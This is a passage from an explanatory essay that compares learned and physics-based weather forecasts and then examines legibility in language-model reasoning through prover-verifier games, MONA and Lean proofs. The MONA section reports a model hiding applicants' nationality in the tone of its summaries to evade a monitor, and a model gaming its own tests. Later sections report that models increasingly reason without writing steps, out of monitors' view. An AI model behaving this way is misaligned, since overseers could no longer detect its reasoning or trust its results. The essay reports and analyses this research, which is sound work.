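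| Ensemble | Reduction in temperature error | Reduction in error for record probability | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | | | 39–45% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

When a heat record occurred, the IFS ensemble's average forecast was off by 2.8 to 4.1 °C, while the learned ensembles' average forecasts were off by 1.4 to 2.9 °C. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every IFS forecast made 12 and 36 hours earlier, but the learned models assigned substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one.

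The correction closed more than half of the gap in overall temperature error between the IFS and WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2's error was about 13% lower than the corrected IFS's, and WeatherGen's was less than 4% lower. People can read the correction formula, even though its numbers come from fitting past errors, so much of the apparent loss of accuracy from using written physics was avoidable. However, the corrected IFS forecast heat records too often.

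These results also depend on which data are treated as the truth. The table uses HRES's starting fields. Against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the IFS gave better record probabilities three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again did better, with errors in record probability 7% to 10% lower after three days and 16% to 19% lower after three and a half.

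Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. In two-day forecasts scored against ERA5, all four beat the IFS ensemble at the threshold for heat and cold records. Three also beat it for wind records, but the fourth, a deliberately small model, did 29% worse. For wind well beyond the old record, two of those three lost their advantage at longer lead times.

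About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from giving less probability to records that did not occur. On the heat records that did occur, its error was 3.1% higher than that of the IFS. Avoiding false alarms improves forecasts, but it does not show that a model predicts unprecedented heat better. The evidence is stronger for extreme cold: when cold broke the record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation, WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of the IFS.

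### Hybrids that keep the equations

Some models combine the two methods. NeuralGCM uses physical equations for the large-scale motion of the air and a neural network for processes too small for its grid. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025), the network trains on the difference between the equations' output and ERA5. One of the soft constraints for bird photographs worked similarly, fitting whatever the named concepts left unexplained.

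Even when a model keeps the physics equations, its learned part may not work in new conditions. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) found that NeuralGCM simulated storms outside the tropics about as well as physics-based climate models, but its performance fell in years outside its training data.

Weather centres more often use *spectral nudging*, in which a full numerical model runs alongside a learned one. The hybrid gradually pulls the numerical model's patterns towards the learned forecast at scales above roughly 2,000 kilometres, while the numerical model's equations determine the smaller features. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared hybrids of this kind from Canada and the United Kingdom with the learned models that guided them. For temperature at a height of about 5.5 kilometres, the hybrids' typical error was 0.1 to 0.2 °C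 larger than the learned models'. The hybrids were still about as accurate as ECMWF's numerical model, which outperformed the other centres' numerical models.

Part of that disadvantage probably comes from the scoring method. A model that forecasts a small storm 100 kilometres from where it occurs loses points both for the storm it predicted and for the one it missed, while a smooth forecast with no storm loses points only for the miss. All the learned models in the comparison had too little variation at scales below about 2,000 kilometres, while the hybrids kept nearly as much as their numerical models. Unlike the learned models, the hybrids also supply all the weather variables that forecasters need.

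### Daily verification as a substitute for recognition

Forecasters can use a pattern that nobody has named because they soon find out whether it works. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues spaced their test forecasts three days apart to make them roughly independent, which gave them 122 global tests from a single year. ECMWF publishes scorecards that compare the AIFS with the IFS, along with a list of known problems for each. Forecasters can therefore quickly spot a learned relation that fails, like the one between soil moisture and rain, even if nobody suspected it.

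Weather forecasts can also be checked regardless of how people act on them. After a heat warning, forecasters can still compare the measured temperature with the forecast, whereas a court that jails a defendant never learns how that person would have behaved if released.

Verification protects people only after a model has made some mistakes, and it protects them least against the rarest events. In the 2022 data of Van Velthoven and colleagues, only 28 combinations of place and time broke a heat record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation, and some of these probably belonged to the same heatwave. Zhang and colleagues recommend running numerical and learned models in parallel. ECMWF does this, and says in its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that it aims to combine their strengths, not replace physical models.

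Evidence also accumulates more slowly for longer-range forecasts. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and a year contains fewer than nine separate six-week periods. Nobody can wait fifty years to check a climate projection, so confidence in it has to rest more heavily on physical understanding and on tests against the past.

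## Language-model reasoning and proofs: the price of being checkable

Someone who asks a language model to solve a hard problem often has to judge the answer by reading the solution, because they can't check it against later events as a weather forecaster can. Here the legibility constraint applies to the reasoning, so an answer counts only if a person or a weaker model can follow the steps that support it.

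Language models usually do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before answering. Developers improve this reasoning with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the steps don't have to make sense to a reader.

### A game with a small verifier

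In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a large model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family in this way on grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

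The researchers then tried a training game between a large model, the *prover*, which writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier*, which judges whether they are correct. In one typical setup, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The game works as follows:

1. The researchers divide the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover.
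2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the first round, it learns from the starting model's solutions.
3. The researchers tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a high reward for a correct solution that the verifier finds convincing. A sneaky prover earns one for a convincing solution with a wrong answer.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins. A trick that fooled the last verifier is now less likely to work, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

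OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives two sneaky answers to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is 45. In round 1, the prover correctly found that Shawna was 9 but wrote that five times nine is 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and got 75 for the father's age.

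If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, the verifier can also learn to score the style and ignore the mathematics, because most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are wrong. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the two kinds of solution apart almost perfectly, but by the last round its performance was close to chance. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a different reward, the two styles remained easy to tell apart and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

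The verifier's size also affected the results. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poorly chosen training settings may also explain the result.

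### The legibility tax

According to OpenAI, the prover-verifier game produced about half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone, which implies that the model started at about 40%. Training with the game therefore led to accuracy about 20 percentage points lower, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

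To test whether the game made solutions easier to check, the researchers gave 75 people a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and 45 seconds to judge each one. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimized ones. With the game, they judged solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds of training. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems.

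This is good evidence that a small verifier can stand in for a hurried human reader. Some of the extra errors on the other model's solutions may be due to their length, since a long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds even if every step is clear. The test also left out about a third of the problems in each round because a model always or never solved them, so it measured how well people could judge a model on problems it solved only some of the time.

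The 20-point loss may be larger than necessary. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could solve the problem first and then write a separate justification, possibly with little or no loss of accuracy. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to follow.

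The experiment covered only one set of grade-school problems, with known answers and fairly standard solutions. The tax might be larger for harder mathematics, because a correct argument may be difficult to break into steps that a weak checker can follow. The game also needs correct answers for training, so developers can't use it directly on questions that nobody can answer. It also depends on reasons that people can put into words, and Kirchner and colleagues note that people easily recognize a face but struggle to explain how.

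### Translating a finished solution

Kim and Lee tested separating the solution from its explanation. They trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, then trained a second model, the *translator*, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check. They also used a sneaky version of the translator, whose task was to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

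| System | Accuracy | Price in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% | |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% | |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% | 0.1 |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% | 34.7 |

The solver and the translated version differ in accuracy by one problem in the test set. The method nearly guarantees such a small difference, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and require the translator to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. The accuracy figures therefore show that the translator can copy an answer, but they don't measure whether its explanations are easier to check.

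The tax of 34.7 points for the original game is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lee used a much weaker model than Kirchner and colleagues and changed several details of the training. Their version of the game achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain in accuracy, compared with half in the original. Their prover also had to write its checkable solution without doing rough work first, whereas the translator could start from the solver's solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of rough work may be another main cause of the tax.

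They did not test the translations on people, and one of their examples suggests that shorter explanations aren't always easier to check. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The translator's early version calculated 126 for today and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, its solution was much shorter but went from 126 to the answer, 168, without showing the addition. A reader can easily supply the missing step here, but this would be harder in a long proof.

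The translation also doesn't reliably show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer. They instruct the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If the solver guessed the right answer or made two errors that cancelled out, the translator could still be rewarded for writing a valid argument that the solver never used.

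For a mathematics problem, it may not matter whether the explanation shows how the model reached its answer, because a valid argument supports the answer wherever it came from. But suppose a bank's model rejects a loan because of the applicant's nationality, and a translator attributes the decision to the applicant's low savings. Even if every step of the explanation were true, it would mislead the reader about why the model rejected the loan.

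### Approving steps before the outcome is known

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of loan decision. Its method changes which plans training reinforces. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each step for the total reward that follows. A first step that looks pointless can therefore get credit for a much later success, even if nobody understands how it helped.

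MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains each step on rᵢ + aᵢ, where rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer estimates this without seeing the result. The model can still learn long plans, but training gives it no reason to take a step whose value the overseer can't recognize.

In the loan experiment, a language model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model monitored the rewriting and penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow (whether their income exceeded their expenses) predicted it only 70% of the time.

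With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary praised her low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income.

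To confirm that the model was using nationality, the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. MONA had prevented the hidden signal and reached roughly the best score possible without it. However, the monitor's penalty did not teach the ordinary model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed it only through tone.

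Excluding nationality could lower accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, measured against the labels in these data. This loss counts as a drawback of the constraint, as it does with recorded race in chest X-rays, even though the constraint was meant to exclude that signal.

In another experiment, whether MONA lowered or raised measured performance depended on the tests used. A model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made a high reward easy to earn. The MONA model earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model at the start to act like a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it.

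Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance when people can't recognize a good plan in advance. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would have found the move difficult or impossible to learn. The researchers don't estimate how large such losses would be, and they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. If the losses turned out to be large, developers would have an incentive to use plans that nobody understands, which is what Christiano and colleagues worry about.

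Overseers can't avoid this loss by judging a step by how it turned out. When approval was based on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized the expected tests and returned the right outputs without solving the problem.

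### Reasoning that models do not write down

The prover-verifier game can make a model's text easier to check, but not the reasoning it leaves unwritten, and models now do more of their reasoning that way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

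凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous limit among tested models was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks, using instructions and output formats that stopped the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. According to a summary from MATS, a research fellowship programme, the length of task that the leading models could complete with 50% success had doubled about once a year for six years and had passed 3 minutes by GPT-5.5. The tests covered many subjects besides mathematics, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 40 minutes for GPT-6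 Astra.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI report that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps. Some changes to a network's design also improve this unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong author draganover collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. Developers would therefore find it hard to keep unwritten reasoning from improving without giving up other improvements they want.

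As a result, how much performance a model loses by having to write legible steps depends more and more on what people want those steps to do. If they want only an argument they can check, the loss may shrink, because a capable model can find the answer by any method and then write a clear justification. The loss may grow if they want the steps to show how the model reached its answer, because developers would have to stop the model from using reasoning it can do without writing.

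Suppose an older model solves 10% of a set of problems without written steps and 60% with them, while a newer model solves 70% without them and 90% with them. Written steps account for at least 50 of the older model's 60 percentage points, but perhaps only 20 of the newer model's 90. A clear solution from the newer model therefore gives a reader much less reason to think the model needed those steps.

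Training may be able to reverse part of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. This made monitoring easier for three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also helped with models that had no such problem. But text, such as a private code, can be informative about an answer without being readable, much like the tone of the loan summaries.

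### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes check a model's work without readable reasoning or an answer key. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check whether every step follows from fixed rules. A model can use any method to find the proof, including unwritten reasoning. As in the search for antibiotics, the restriction applies only to what people accept at the end.

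In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of true-or-false variables and c is some fixed number above zero. Refuting it requires showing that, however small c is, some algorithm eventually beats that rate. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

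Because Lean had checked the proof, people could accept the result without trusting the model, following its reasoning, or finding its approach promising in advance. An overseer who approved only steps that looked useful might have stopped this work early, since so much research assumed that the hypothesis was true. A proof checker lets people keep discoveries like this refutation, which MONA might lose.

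A certificate from Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the rules, assuming the checker works correctly. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. If the formal definition of running time had left out part of the computation, Lean could have certified a much less interesting theorem. Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the whole proof, but it relies on human understanding.

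Understanding the proof as well lets researchers try its ideas on other problems, and a simpler proof can show which ideas are essential. In November 2026, an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and people accepted the result before mathematicians worked out the reasons for it. The theorem limits how much less of its input a quantum computer can read than an ordinary one when answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that experts have worked through it and understood it.

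Accepting only machine-checked proofs can also mean rejecting true results, because a model may be unable to prove them formally. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of 56 research-level tasks that involved formalizing mathematics in Lean. If all 56 results are true, a rule that accepted only the model's checked proofs would have rejected one in eight of them. One success was a theorem from 2006. The model could not get the published proof to work in Lean, so it found another way to prove the theorem, which the checker accepted.

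Most decisions have no such checker, because nobody can state the question exactly or write rules that settle it. No set of axioms implies that a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia, and people disagree about what makes a loan decision fair. Even a grade-school word problem must first be translated into equations. Lean could confirm that 3 × 5 × 5 is 75, but only someone who read the original problem would notice that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five times.
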